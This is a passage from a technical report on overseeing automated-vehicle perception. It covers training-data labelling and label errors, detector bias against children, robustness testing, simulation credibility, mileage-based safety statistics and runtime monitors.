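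Suppose a company puts 30 drivers in a simulator, has the system miss one pedestrian during each drive, and all 30 drivers brake in time. If drivers failed to brake in time in 9.5 per cent of such cases, 30 successes in a row would still occur about one time in twenty. To rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence, the company would need about 300 drivers without a single failure. It could not instead test 30 drivers ten times each, because people who have just seen the system miss a pedestrian watch it more closely than they would on an ordinary commute.

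Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with experiments, which would be used where the checklist gives no clear answer. For cars, it would be better to choose the method according to the overseer's role. If a manufacturer's safety case relies on a driver to catch perception errors within seconds, the authority should ask for experimental evidence that drivers do catch them. If it doesn't, as with a driverless taxi, a functional test of the stop control may be enough to assess the passenger's oversight, and the authority can focus on oversight by the engineers.

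Engineers are also much easier to test. A company can hide known errors in recordings of ordinary drives and count how many its reviewing engineers find. It can test them on hundreds of errors a week without endangering anyone, and repeat the test after every update.

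## Data governance: human decisions before and during training

Engineers largely determine what a perception module will recognise when they choose and label its training images, which in effect serve as its specification. Ullrich and colleagues note that training data contain the developers' assumptions about how the system should behave, while test data reflect their assumptions about where people will use it. Leaving snow out of the training images is a design decision, and if the test images also lack snow, the test results will not reveal the omission.

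A written specification takes a reviewer a day or two to read, but a dataset of a million images is too large for anyone to examine in full. Reviewers therefore depend on records of the decisions behind the images. Article 10 of the AI Act and ISO/PAS 8800 call for this kind of evidence.

| Step | What a person decides | Record that lets someone else check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data needs | Which conditions and road users in the ODD need examples, and how many | List of conditions with target and actual counts |
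| Collection | Where, when and with which sensors to record | Routes, dates, weather, calibration logs |
| Sampling | Which of the recorded frames to label | Selection rule; counts before and after |
| Label rules | What counts as a pedestrian and what to leave unlabelled | Labelling manual, including old versions |
| Label checks | How many labels to check and how many errors to accept | Error rate from an independent second labelling |
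| Split | Which recordings to keep back for testing | Places, dates and recordings in each set |
| Version control | When a change creates a new version | Identifier tying each network to its images and labels |
| Field failures | Which failures go into training and which into tests | Log from each incident to the added images and the retest |

### Deciding what to record

Suppose the ODD covers city streets by day and night, in dry weather and rain. Four kinds of light, three of weather, five of street and ten of road user make 600 combinations, and most of them rarely occur in ordinary driving. An engineer has to decide which ones are worth searching for. Driving experience is a poor guide, because the hard cases for an automated vehicle can be very different from those for a human driver, as experts concluded at a workshop described in *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated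 and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023). Engineers find some of these cases only by running an early version of the network and studying its mistakes.

A tick beside "night" or "rain" on the list is weak evidence that a dataset covers those conditions adequately. *nuScenes* (2020) describes a public driving dataset from the United States and Singapore that includes both. On the night scenes, a lidar-based detector scored 36 per cent lower than on the full validation set, and two camera-based detectors scored 55 and 58 per cent lower. Rain made much less difference, but in nuScenes a scene counts as rainy if there are drops on the windscreen, even if the rain has stopped. A reviewer needs to know that definition before accepting that the dataset covers driving in heavy rain.

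Ordinary driving also records some types of road user far more often than others. The *data card nuScenes*, a summary of the dataset's contents, lists 208,240 boxes around adults, 2,066 around children and 503 in the wheelchair class. The number of different people is smaller because labellers box the same person in multiple frames.

Engineers can collect more images of rare road users by driving near schools and hospitals, keeping every frame that shows one, or staging scenes. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, staged scenes in a university car park in Montreal, filming volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes and labelling over 28,000 images. The volunteers were graduate students who did not need the aids, and the camera stood on a four-metre pole. Such images can help a network learn the shape of a wheelchair, but they are weak evidence of how well a car would detect someone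 who uses one every day.

### How a label rule becomes behaviour

Labellers need a rule for a person pushing a bicycle, as the woman in Tempe was. *Mixed Signals* (2025), another driving dataset, defines a pedestrian as anyone travelling on foot and gives bicycles their own class, so she would be labelled as a pedestrian beside a bicycle. The box labels from Waymo, the driverless taxi company, have only four classes: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. A labeller must call her a pedestrian or a cyclist, and no class fits the bicycle alone. Waymo's pixel-by-pixel labels have separate classes for pedestrians, cyclists and bicycles.

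The choice of class matters because later software acts on it. Someone pushing a bicycle moves at walking speed and can stop or turn on the spot, so "pedestrian" gives the prediction stage the better starting point. But a box that encloses only the person's body leaves out nearly two metres of bicycle that the car must also avoid. Labelling both objects preserves this information. Labellers can also record a relation between two objects, and ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle development, gives pedestrian and bicycle as an example. Recording the relation helps only if the prediction software uses it. Otherwise the software may forecast separate paths for the person and the bicycle.

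Using any one of these rules consistently works better than mixing them. If half the labellers choose "pedestrian" and half "cyclist", training pushes the network towards splitting its confidence between the two, and a small change in the view can then flip the predicted label. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) accordingly ranks consistency first among its criteria for annotation quality.

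Choosing to leave something unlabelled is also a labelling rule. The nuScenes team labelled 23 classes, then reduced them to ten for its detection task by merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. It removed wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices such as scooters. Scarcity was only part of the reason, because the team merged police officers into the pedestrian class even though they had 727 annotations, fewer than the 1,072 for strollers.

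Training usually treats anything without a box as background, so each time the network detects an unboxed wheelchair user, the training algorithm makes that detection less likely. The network may still respond to the person's head and shoulders, but a benchmark without the class cannot measure this. A developer could avoid the problem by changing one line in the table that maps the original classes to the training classes, and a reviewer should ask to see that table.

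### How many labels are wrong

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers relabel four public image datasets, two of which, KITTI and Cityscapes, show street scenes. The workers marked every possible object with a point, drew a box around each and then voted on its class, with at least eleven votes per box. The researchers compared the result with the original labels using a broad count of every object that won at least half the vote and a strict count of only those at least 40 pixels tall that won at least 80 per cent.

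| Error, as a share of the original labels | KITTI, broad | KITTI, strict | Cityscapes, broad | Cityscapes, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 57.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Badly placed box | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

KITTI's 57 per cent includes objects that the original labellers deliberately left unlabelled in areas they marked as "don't care" regions, so it does not measure carelessness. The strict figures are a fairer guide to mistakes about clearly visible objects. The same group's earlier *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that at least 18 per cent of KITTI's pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate.

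The new labels greatly changed test scores. Average precision, the usual score, runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the labelled objects with fewer false detections. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general detector without that training, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable across the four datasets, but on both driving datasets a different detector came first after the relabelling.

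RT-DETR learned the labellers' omissions. When such a network fails to detect a distant, half-hidden pedestrian, it may be accurately reproducing its training labels, in which case an engineer who looks for a fault in the network will not find one.

Boxes can also be in the wrong place. A lidar scans its surroundings piece by piece, so a fast vehicle moves while the sensor is measuring it. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of position, with the worst errors around fast-moving objects. The errors affected benchmark results by more than a new leading method usually improves on the previous one. A team that picks a detector because it leads by a point or two may be picking the one that best fits the errors.

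### Finding the errors

Software can help by comparing a detector's output with the labels and flagging disagreements for a person to check. In tests by Penquitt and colleagues, the simplest method worked best. It started with the unlabelled objects that the detector was most confident about. On Cityscapes, at the setting with the best balance, 28 per cent of flagged items were real errors, and the method found 44 per cent of all errors. Checking every disagreement would have found almost all the errors, but only 1.5 per cent of the items checked would have been errors. More elaborate methods, which had done well on artificially inserted errors, did worse on real ones.

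A list of corrected errors does not show how many remain. *AutoVDC* (2025) used a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to identify 39 wrong annotations in a KITTI test set, but the set may contain more. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* found that poor annotators may introduce more errors than they fix.

A better record is the error rate in a random sample that other people relabel without seeing the first labels. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* reports that labelling nuScenes took about 7,937 hours and cost 100,000 dollars. At the same rate, relabelling 2 per cent of it would be affordable, taking about 160 hours and costing 2,000 dollars.

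### Automatic labels and synthetic images

Companies record far more images than people can label, so they also use a large network to label images for the smaller network that will run in the car. The large network is more accurate because it can spend more time on each image and use later frames, but its mistakes still become part of the specification. If it misses wheelchair users at dusk, the training set has no boxes around them and the smaller network learns to treat them as background. If the large network also labelled the test set, they will be missing from those labels too, and the smaller network's failure to detect them will not count as an error.

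The test set therefore needs labels made by people, especially for rare road users. Waymo warns that people have not comprehensively verified one set of automatically generated body-joint labels, and that these were checked against a sparse set of human-verified labels. A reviewer would want to know who appears in the human-verified set, because agreement on ordinary adults doesn't show that the labels are accurate for children or people on crutches.

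A developer can also test the labelling model for bias before using it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) did this for a collection of web images. Its person detector found roughly 82 to 83 per cent of people across demographic groups, with slightly better results for darker skin. The differences were small, but the detector missed about one person in six in every group, so its labels were incomplete. These results may not hold for driving, because web photographs differ from what a car's camera records at night.

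People work faster when they confirm a machine's labels than when they label from scratch, but they tend to agree with the label they are shown. Penquitt and colleagues compared labellers who saw a proposed class with others who did not. On Cityscapes, the proposed class received on average 6.1 percentage points more of the vote when labellers saw it, but there was no such effect on KITTI. The record of a label check should state whether the company showed labellers a proposed class.

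Synthetic images come from a simulator, which places every object and can therefore label each one exactly. Ullrich and colleagues see a significant advantage in generating dangerous scenes, such as a child running into the road, without putting anyone at risk, but warn about the gap between simulation and reality. Somebody also has to design the simulated people, and a designer who always seats wheelchair users upright in good light will leave out the difficult examples even after producing thousands. Liu and colleagues mention an existing simulated dataset with wheelchairs and canes, but point out that simulated data often lack the complexity of real scenes. Training on synthetic images is reasonable as long as the final test uses real ones.

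### Splits, versions and failures on the road

Developers keep part of the data out of training to test the network on new images. They need to divide the data by recording rather than by frame, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and testing on one after training on the other is almost the same as testing on the training data. In Liu and colleagues' dataset, 799 of the 5,156 test frames come from a video that also supplied most of the training frames, and all the recording took place in one car park on one day. The scores are useful for comparing detectors, but they poorly predict performance on another street in another season. A company entering a new city should reserve all the data from a whole district for testing.

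Version control matters because a score depends on the particular network, images and labels used. The same RT-DETR network scored 78.5 and 27.3 on the same set of images. If a company changes its labelling manual and retrains at the same time, it can't tell which change raised the score unless it has kept the old labels and also tested the new network against them.

Ullrich and colleagues describe two remedies for when a car on the road fails to detect someone. The developers can narrow the system's scope until their assumptions hold again, or they can change the system. If the car failed to detect a man carrying a ladder, retraining might mean collecting 200 images of people with long objects and using half for training and half for testing. Engineers also rerun all earlier tests to catch new errors. Once the original incident is in the training set, it can no longer serve as an independent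 test.

This loop mostly returns failures that somebody noticed. If the car misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, the driver may never know, and the image stays in storage with thousands of others. Engineers can look for such cases by running a stronger network over stored recordings, but this method has the same weakness as automatic labelling.

### Which pedestrians detectors miss

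In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors, four general and four specialised in pedestrians, on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian's apparent age and gender, and a third settled disagreements. For skin tone, the team used only the existing labels from one United States dataset, because the European datasets showed too few people with dark skin. The study included only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing blocking the view of them. A detection counted if its box overlapped the labelled box by more than half.

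| Group | People labelled | Missed, average of eight detectors | Missed by Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.75% | 5.24% |
| Children | 591 | 43.89% | 26.06% |
| Light skin | 2,724 | 30.15% | 5.91% |
| Dark skin | 789 | 29.71% | 3.30% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate detectors for adults, missed children five times as often as adults, a difference of 21 percentage points. Even with only 591 children, the sampling error on its miss rate for children is about 3.5 points either way, far too small to explain that difference. At night the average miss rate rose to 38 per cent for adults and 63 per cent for children, although the largest night dataset contained only 68 children.

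Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children partly because of size, since children fill fewer pixels and undetected pedestrians of any age tended to have small bounding boxes. If size is the only reason, a sharper camera would help more than adding photographs of children to the training data.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues found almost no difference on average, and three of the general detectors missed people with light skin slightly more often. An earlier study, cited in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), found 2.8 per cent lower precision for people with darker skin in poor light. Li and colleagues' result rests on one dataset, so a manufacturer still has to test its own detector. Li and colleagues found no gender difference by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.6 per cent of women and 33.2 per cent of men.

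Later work has mostly extended these tests instead of repeating them. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and compared detection across poses, without retesting age or skin tone. The detectors more often missed people seen from the side, people with their legs together and people with straight arms. Missing people seen from the side matters most for safety, because they are usually crossing the road. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests general-purpose AI models for bias at a different stage, the decision to give way to a pedestrian.

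These percentages do not measure the chance that a car will hit someone, because the detectors were research models working on single images, whereas a car has many frames and often radar or lidar as well. The figures also depend on the confidence threshold. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, raising it from 0 to 0.75 increased the miss rate of one detector, ALFNet, from 7 to 61 per cent. Kriston and colleagues concluded that there were not enough data to assess the fairness of complete vehicles or how it affects safety. The companies that operate the vehicles are best placed to supply those data.

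### Fifty wheelchair users among 10,000 pedestrians

Suppose a manufacturer tests its detector on 10,000 pedestrians, 50 of whom use wheelchairs, and the detector misses 5 of the 50. The observed miss rate for wheelchair users is 10 per cent, but with so few of them in the test, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 22 per cent.

The overall miss rate can hide a complete failure to detect a small group. If a detector misses five of 50 wheelchair users and 2 per cent of the other 9,950 pedestrians, its overall miss rate is 2.04 per cent. If it missed all 50 wheelchair users, the overall rate would still be only 2.49 per cent. A reviewer should therefore ask for the figures by group before looking at the total.

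The reviewer may conclude that the detector is worse for wheelchair users if it misses 2 per cent of other pedestrians, because a detector with a true miss rate of 2 per cent would miss five or more out of 50 in only about one in 300 such tests. If it misses 5 per cent of other pedestrians, the same result would occur by chance in about one test in ten, so the test is inconclusive. In that case the manufacturer may not claim that the detector works equally well for both groups, since the true miss rate for wheelchair users could still be 20 per cent.

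The calculation assumes 50 different people in separate situations. If the 50 boxes show five people in successive frames of video, the real uncertainty is much greater. The reviewer should also count the groups being compared, because among twenty groups with no real difference, on average one will look unusual at this level of confidence.

To narrow the interval to about 3 points either side of 10 per cent, the manufacturer would need images of nearly 400 wheelchair users. Collecting these takes time, but the reviewer can look at the five missed people immediately. If all five were in shadow, or if someone was pushing each of them, the engineers know which images to collect first, and the manufacturer has grounds to keep the car out of those conditions until a larger test is complete.

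## Robustness: what testing before release can show

A test set with fifty wheelchair users can suggest that a detector performs poorly on them, but it is too small to rule that out. Whoever decides to release an automated vehicle faces the same difficulty for every road, season and kind of road user in the operational design domain (ODD). Tests can show how well the detector works in some of these cases, but no affordable amount of testing is enough for others.

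A perception module is robust if it keeps working when conditions differ from those in its training data. The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) separates malfunctions that appear in natural driving from those that an adversary causes on purpose. Natural malfunctions come either from rain, glare and dirt, which change how familiar things look, or from objects and scenes that never appeared in training. Testers can reproduce rain, glare and dirt, but they can reproduce new objects and scenes only if somebody has thought of them.

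### Rain, snow and darkness

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving, then tested them without further training on a second dataset recorded in fog, rain or snow, or at night. The table shows how far average precision fell from the clear-weather score, as a range across the five detectors.

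| Condition | Test images | Loss, average of four classes | Loss for people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% | 9–13% |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% | 1–11% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% | 21–27% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% | 35–49% |

The average for night gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people, although the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, and scores for both fell sharply. The drop in the score for people is more reliable because it is based on 829 people. Some of the drop in scores may also come from switching to a dataset with different cameras and streets. This effect is probably small for cars, since all five detectors scored almost as well on cars in snow as in clear weather. The study did not cover glare or a dirty lens.

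Mahin and colleagues rank Faster R-CNN as the most robust detector because it kept 80 per cent of its clear-weather score. YOLO11m kept 75 per cent, but it started from a higher score and still beat Faster R-CNN in all four conditions, so a company that chose by the robustness index would get the worse detector.

The networks' confidence scores gave little warning of missed people. YOLO11m found 55 per cent of people in clear daylight and 36 per cent at night, yet its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.021 to 0.014. Calibration error is calculated only from the boxes that a network outputs, so it excludes missed people, who have no box or confidence score.

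According to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), bad weather reduces camera contrast and scatters lidar's light, which makes its data sparse, while radar is less affected but gives only coarse shapes. A car that combines these sensors should do better than these camera-only detectors, as long as its sensors do not all degrade at the same time.

### Objects and scenes missing from training

Most detectors can label only the object classes they were trained on. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) gives the example of a dead animal on the road, which a car must react to even if its detector has no class for it. Detectors can also fail on familiar objects in unfamiliar positions. In Taiwan in 2020, a Level 2 car drove into an overturned truck on a highway. The Joint Research Centre cites preliminary studies suggesting that the cameras may have registered the truck's white roof as an overexposed part of the scene.

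*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests this in a common way. The researchers trained a network on Cityscapes street scenes into which they had pasted objects from an unrelated image collection. They then tested how well it marked the pixels of unknown objects in five benchmarks containing animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. The main error measure is the share of ordinary pixels that trigger the alarm when it is set to catch 95 per cent of the unknown pixels. On a two-megapixel image, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean 20,000 wrongly marked pixels per frame, more than four times the area of a 40-by-110-pixel box around a pedestrian.

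Such benchmarks contain only the unexpected objects their makers collected. *2COOOL* (2025), a workshop on unlabelled road hazards, cites a survey finding that even driving datasets with dozens of classes lack the rare examples needed for a proper assessment. Once a benchmark is published, developers can train on similar objects, which makes it a weaker test. A good score is fair evidence that a module will detect the kinds of hazard in the benchmark, such as boxes and stray animals, but weak evidence that it will detect one the benchmark lacks, such as an overturned truck.

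### Deliberate manipulation

Researchers have repeatedly shown that altering a traffic sign can make a network miss or misread it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether published attacks also work on commercially available cars. The tests covered four car models from best-selling US brands, using stop signs and 25 mph signs, and the attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers, but the attacks that did work were highly reliable.

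One likely reason is that the software in these cars stores each detected sign until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker has to fool the network throughout the approach. Faking a sign is easier because one false detection is enough. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for this memory, some attack success rates of roughly 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less. The software around the network made its errors less harmful here and more harmful in Tempe, so testing the network alone would have given the wrong impression of the car in both cases.

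Twenty-eight failed attacks are less reassuring than 28 safe trips in the rain, because an attacker looks for a network's weaknesses and will repeat whatever works. Fernández Llorca and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to have full access to the network so that they can look for its worst case. They also distinguish accuracy without an attacker from accuracy under attack. The two can differ greatly if someone has tampered with the training data, because the network may pass every ordinary test and fail only when a chosen pattern appears. In 2024 they knew of no such incident.

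### Why average accuracy is a poor measure of safety

Standard scores count each missed object once, wherever it is. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a person standing in its lane. If *v* is its speed, *R* the distance and *t* the delay before the brakes act, the braking needed to stop in time is

*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*)).

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car that detects the person at 100 metres has to brake at 1.0 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. At 10 metres it would need 16.5 m/s², but emergency braking on a good road achieves only about 10 m/s². Average precision gives equal weight to a miss at either distance, although a miss at 100 metres is harmless if the detector corrects it within a second or two, while one at 10 metres means a collision.

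In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) use this kind of calculation to weight errors. For a missed object, they record the hardest braking it would have required at any moment while the system missed it. For a false object, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking for it. They also calculate how sharply the car would have to steer to avoid each object.

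They applied these measures to three detection and tracking systems on two public datasets. Between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The measures also changed how the systems compared. For cars in the nuScenes dataset, AB3DMOT produced fewer false objects than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its false objects lasted longer and would have caused about 50 per cent more needless loss of speed. One of them stayed some 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds.

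The weak point of these measures is deciding which objects the car could have hit. The main filter that Kaul and colleagues use ignores lanes, and about 90 per cent of the missed cars it rated as critical in nuScenes were outside the car's path. A stricter filter cut the number of critical misses from 2,946 to 47, but it may overlook collisions that become possible when somebody changes course. Kaul and colleagues advise against using the measures for certification but recommend them for finding errors worth examining, which helps an engineer who has thousands of errors and time to look at only fifty.

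Other measures weight different factors. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) penalises placing an object farther away than it is, because the car would then brake too late. *EPSM* (2025) includes how severe the collision would be. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines detection quality, relevance and time into one score to make systems easy to compare. One score is a poor basis for a release decision, since thousands of harmless detections can outweigh a child missed at 10 metres. The people deciding should see the worst misses individually.

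### What simulation, track and road tests reveal

| Test | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Effects of rare and dangerous combinations, repeated with small changes | Failures caused by details that the simulator leaves out |
| Test track | Whether the real car, with its own sensors and brakes, stops for a known target | The variety of real people, clothing, vehicles and backgrounds |
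| Public road | Situations that nobody thought to test, in their natural mix | Events too rare to occur during the test |

Simulation is the only safe way to test many dangerous combinations of conditions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulated test in which perception broke down severely when extreme weather coincided with a tree partly covering a stop sign. A test team might wait years to encounter that combination on the road.

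Track tests are precise. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe dummies on self-driving platforms that a car can run over without damage, and instruments that measure the car's position to within a centimetre. But testers usually treat the car as a black box, so they see that it stopped without knowing what it detected. It might have reacted to the platform rather than the dummy. Kriston and colleagues suggest that explanations of the system's output could help testers tell whether a car passed because it recognised the scene. A simpler first step is for the authority to ask for a list of the objects the car detected in each run.

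Road tests have the advantage that nobody has to imagine the situations in advance. However, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that road tests expose other road users to the failures the tests are meant to find.

### Checking whether a simulator is credible

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Engineers will be overconfident if the simulator is easier than real driving, because the real car will fail where the simulated one passed, and they will waste time on faults that do not exist if it is harder.

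For camera data, researchers can compare simulated and real images directly, for instance in texture and contrast. A more useful check is to film a real scene, rebuild it in the simulator and run the same detector on both versions. Researchers then need to compare which objects the detector misses as well as how many. It could miss 5 per cent of people in each version, for example, but only distant people in the real images and only nearby people in the simulated ones.

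Of the 235 studies, 132 made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. Only 61 used more than one of four types of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Most therefore cannot show whether a difference between simulated and real images would change what the car does.

In *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density*, Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026) propose checking simulated lidar by counting how many laser points land on an object at each distance. They recorded a pedestrian and a car moving away from a real sensor, then recreated both scenes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Their score is 1 minus the average relative difference between the real and simulated point counts, so 1 means the counts match exactly.

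With settings copied from the sensor's datasheet, the simulator scored 0.21 for the pedestrian and 0.27 for the car. CARLA spaces the laser beams evenly, but the real sensor concentrates 104 of its 128 beams in a narrow band around the horizon. After the team changed the simulator's source code to match the real beam angles, the scores rose to 0.56 and 0.71, but the number of points on the pedestrian was still off by an average of 44 per cent. The team analysed one run for each case and did not test whether a detector would perform differently.

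The score has a familiar flaw, because it counts an error at 10 metres the same as one at 100. A third configuration covered only the band around the horizon and put too few points on nearby objects, yet it scored 0.558 for the pedestrian, compared with 0.559 for the best configuration. Engineers testing emergency braking should look at the first 30 metres separately.

Simulated weather needs to be checked separately. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) notes that bad weather in CARLA mainly affects the camera, while lidar and radar remain idealised. A fog test in the standard simulator would therefore overstate the performance of a car that relies on lidar. The researchers added weather effects to the lidar data but left the radar data unchanged because they had no validated model for it.

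Outsiders can rarely confirm such checks. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five frameworks for assessing simulations and finds that they rely largely on self-reported information, which is a serious weakness when an outside supplier provides the model. An authority could reduce this problem by choosing some of the manufacturer's simulated tests and having them repeated on a track with the real car.

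### Why mileage alone cannot prove safety

Road testing measures the distance driven without a failure, a figure that seems to need no simulator or list of scenarios. If a car has the same small probability *p* of failing on every kilometre, independently of the others, the chance that it drives *n* kilometres without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A long run without failures makes high values of *p* implausible. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run of *n* trials without failures would have a 5 per cent chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

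To show that a car fails less than once per 100 million kilometres, a company would need about 300 million kilometres without a failure. A hundred test cars that each drive 100,000 kilometres a year would take 30 years to cover that distance. A single failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 474 million kilometres. Lambertenghi and colleagues also give a figure of hundreds of millions of kilometres for showing that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers.

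A car with a true failure rate of one per 200 million kilometres, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing the test by completing 300 million kilometres without a failure.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 2 per cent of the distance was in rain at night, the company has 6 million kilometres of evidence for those conditions, which rules out only failure rates above one per 2 million kilometres. Companies can collect evidence faster by counting milder events such as hard braking, but they then have to show that fewer of these events mean fewer deaths.

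### What a software update does to the evidence

The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same, but retraining the network may change it. If the hundred test cars receive a new network every three months, each version drives only 2.5 million kilometres. If a version has no failures, that distance supports an upper bound of one failure per 830,000 kilometres, which is 120 times the target rate.

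Stored recordings remain useful after an update. Engineers can run the new network on them and compare its output with the old network's, concentrating on places where the two disagree. If the new version detects everyone the old one did, and more, this is good evidence that perception has not become worse in those situations. It is weaker evidence about driving, because a car that brakes earlier would have recorded different images from that moment on. Recordings are also less useful if the company moves or replaces a camera.

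The company could carry over all its earlier mileage only by showing that the update cannot have made anything worse. It could plausibly show this for a corrected speed limit in a map, but doing so for a retrained detector is very hard because new training images have side effects.

### How testing by scenario shortens the task

Most of those 300 million kilometres would be uneventful. Scenario-based testing skips them and concentrates on situations where a failure could hurt someone. The failure rate from a scenario is how often it occurs per kilometre multiplied by the probability that the car fails in it.

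Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car at night once per million kilometres. If the car passes 300 independent tests of this situation, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on its probability of failure. The failure rate for this scenario is then at most one per 100 million kilometres. Establishing the same bound by driving on roads would take 300 million kilometres without such a failure.

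This saves a lot of testing, but the accuracy of the result depends on the estimate of how often the scenario occurs. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as assumed, the bound is ten times too low. The tests must also vary as the real situation does, because 300 runs towards the same dummy in the same light are closer to one test than to 300. The bounds for different scenarios also add up, so ten scenarios, each with a bound of one failure per 100 million kilometres, together allow up to ten failures over that distance.

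The most serious objection concerns scenarios missing from the list. Kriston and colleagues consider it infeasible to test unlimited variations of traffic, so "full coverage" can only mean coverage of the list. Collecting scenarios from real driving helps, but the selection rule can exclude important ones. The pipeline in *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of rare driving scenes, keeps an unusual scene only if the unusual element clearly changed the recording vehicle's behaviour. If the vehicle failed to react to a hazard and got past it by luck, the scene would be left out.

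### What a release decision can rest on

The person who approves a release can have results for each condition and road user, a list of the worst misses, simulations checked against reality for the same purpose, and failure bounds for the scenarios on the list, but not proof that the car is safe. The safety case uses this evidence to support claims about the car. For example, night recordings, track tests and simulated variations might support the claim that it stops for pedestrians at night at up to 50 km/h. The safety case should also state the assumptions, such as clean lenses and working headlights.

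A company that writes its own safety case has a motive to look for supporting evidence and stop when it has enough. The argument can also omit a hazard even if every step is correct, just as Uber's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. A safety case cannot prevent either problem, but its advantage over a total of test kilometres is that it contains specific written assumptions that an outside assessor can challenge.

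The person who approves a release has more time and more options than anyone else who oversees perception. They can delay the release, lower the maximum speed or remove conditions from the ODD. If they are also responsible for the launch date, they have a role conflict, and somebody without that responsibility should be able to veto the release.

Suppose the car has taken 300 varied tests with pedestrians by day and 40 at night, and has passed them all. We can be 95 per cent confident that its probability of failing a test is below 1 per cent by day, but only that it is below about 7 per cent at night. This evidence supports a release for daylight only. About 260 more successful night tests would lower the night-time bound to 1 per cent.

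## Runtime monitors: when the system can tell that its perception is failing

A car that has passed every daylight test will still make perception errors on the road. Unless someone happens to be watching the right spot, a person can help only if the system detects the error and alerts them. A runtime monitor does this by checking, during driving, whether the rest of the car can rely on the perception output.

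A runtime monitor has no correct labels to compare the perception module's output with, so it has to infer errors from indirect signs. The table lists the main kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | Input | What it computes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | The detector's own scores | Whether scores are unusually low | A missed object has no score |
| Ensemble | One frame, processed by several networks | How much their outputs differ | Networks trained on the same labels share mistakes |
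| Out-of-distribution detection | The image, or values inside the network | How far the frame differs from the training data | Errors on ordinary-looking frames |
| Sensor cross-check | Separate object lists from camera, radar and lidar | Objects that appear on one list only | One cause affects every sensor |
| Consistency over time | Recent frames and tracks | Objects that vanish, jump or change class | An object missed in every frame |
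| ODD check | Position, speed, time, weather readings | Whether each reading is within its limit | A condition that nothing measures |

### Unusual input and actual errors

Some monitors look for unusual input and others for perception errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) explain that these are different targets because a network can be right about an unusual image and wrong about a familiar one. One of their networks still classified 80 per cent of pictures correctly at twice the normal brightness, but misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on.

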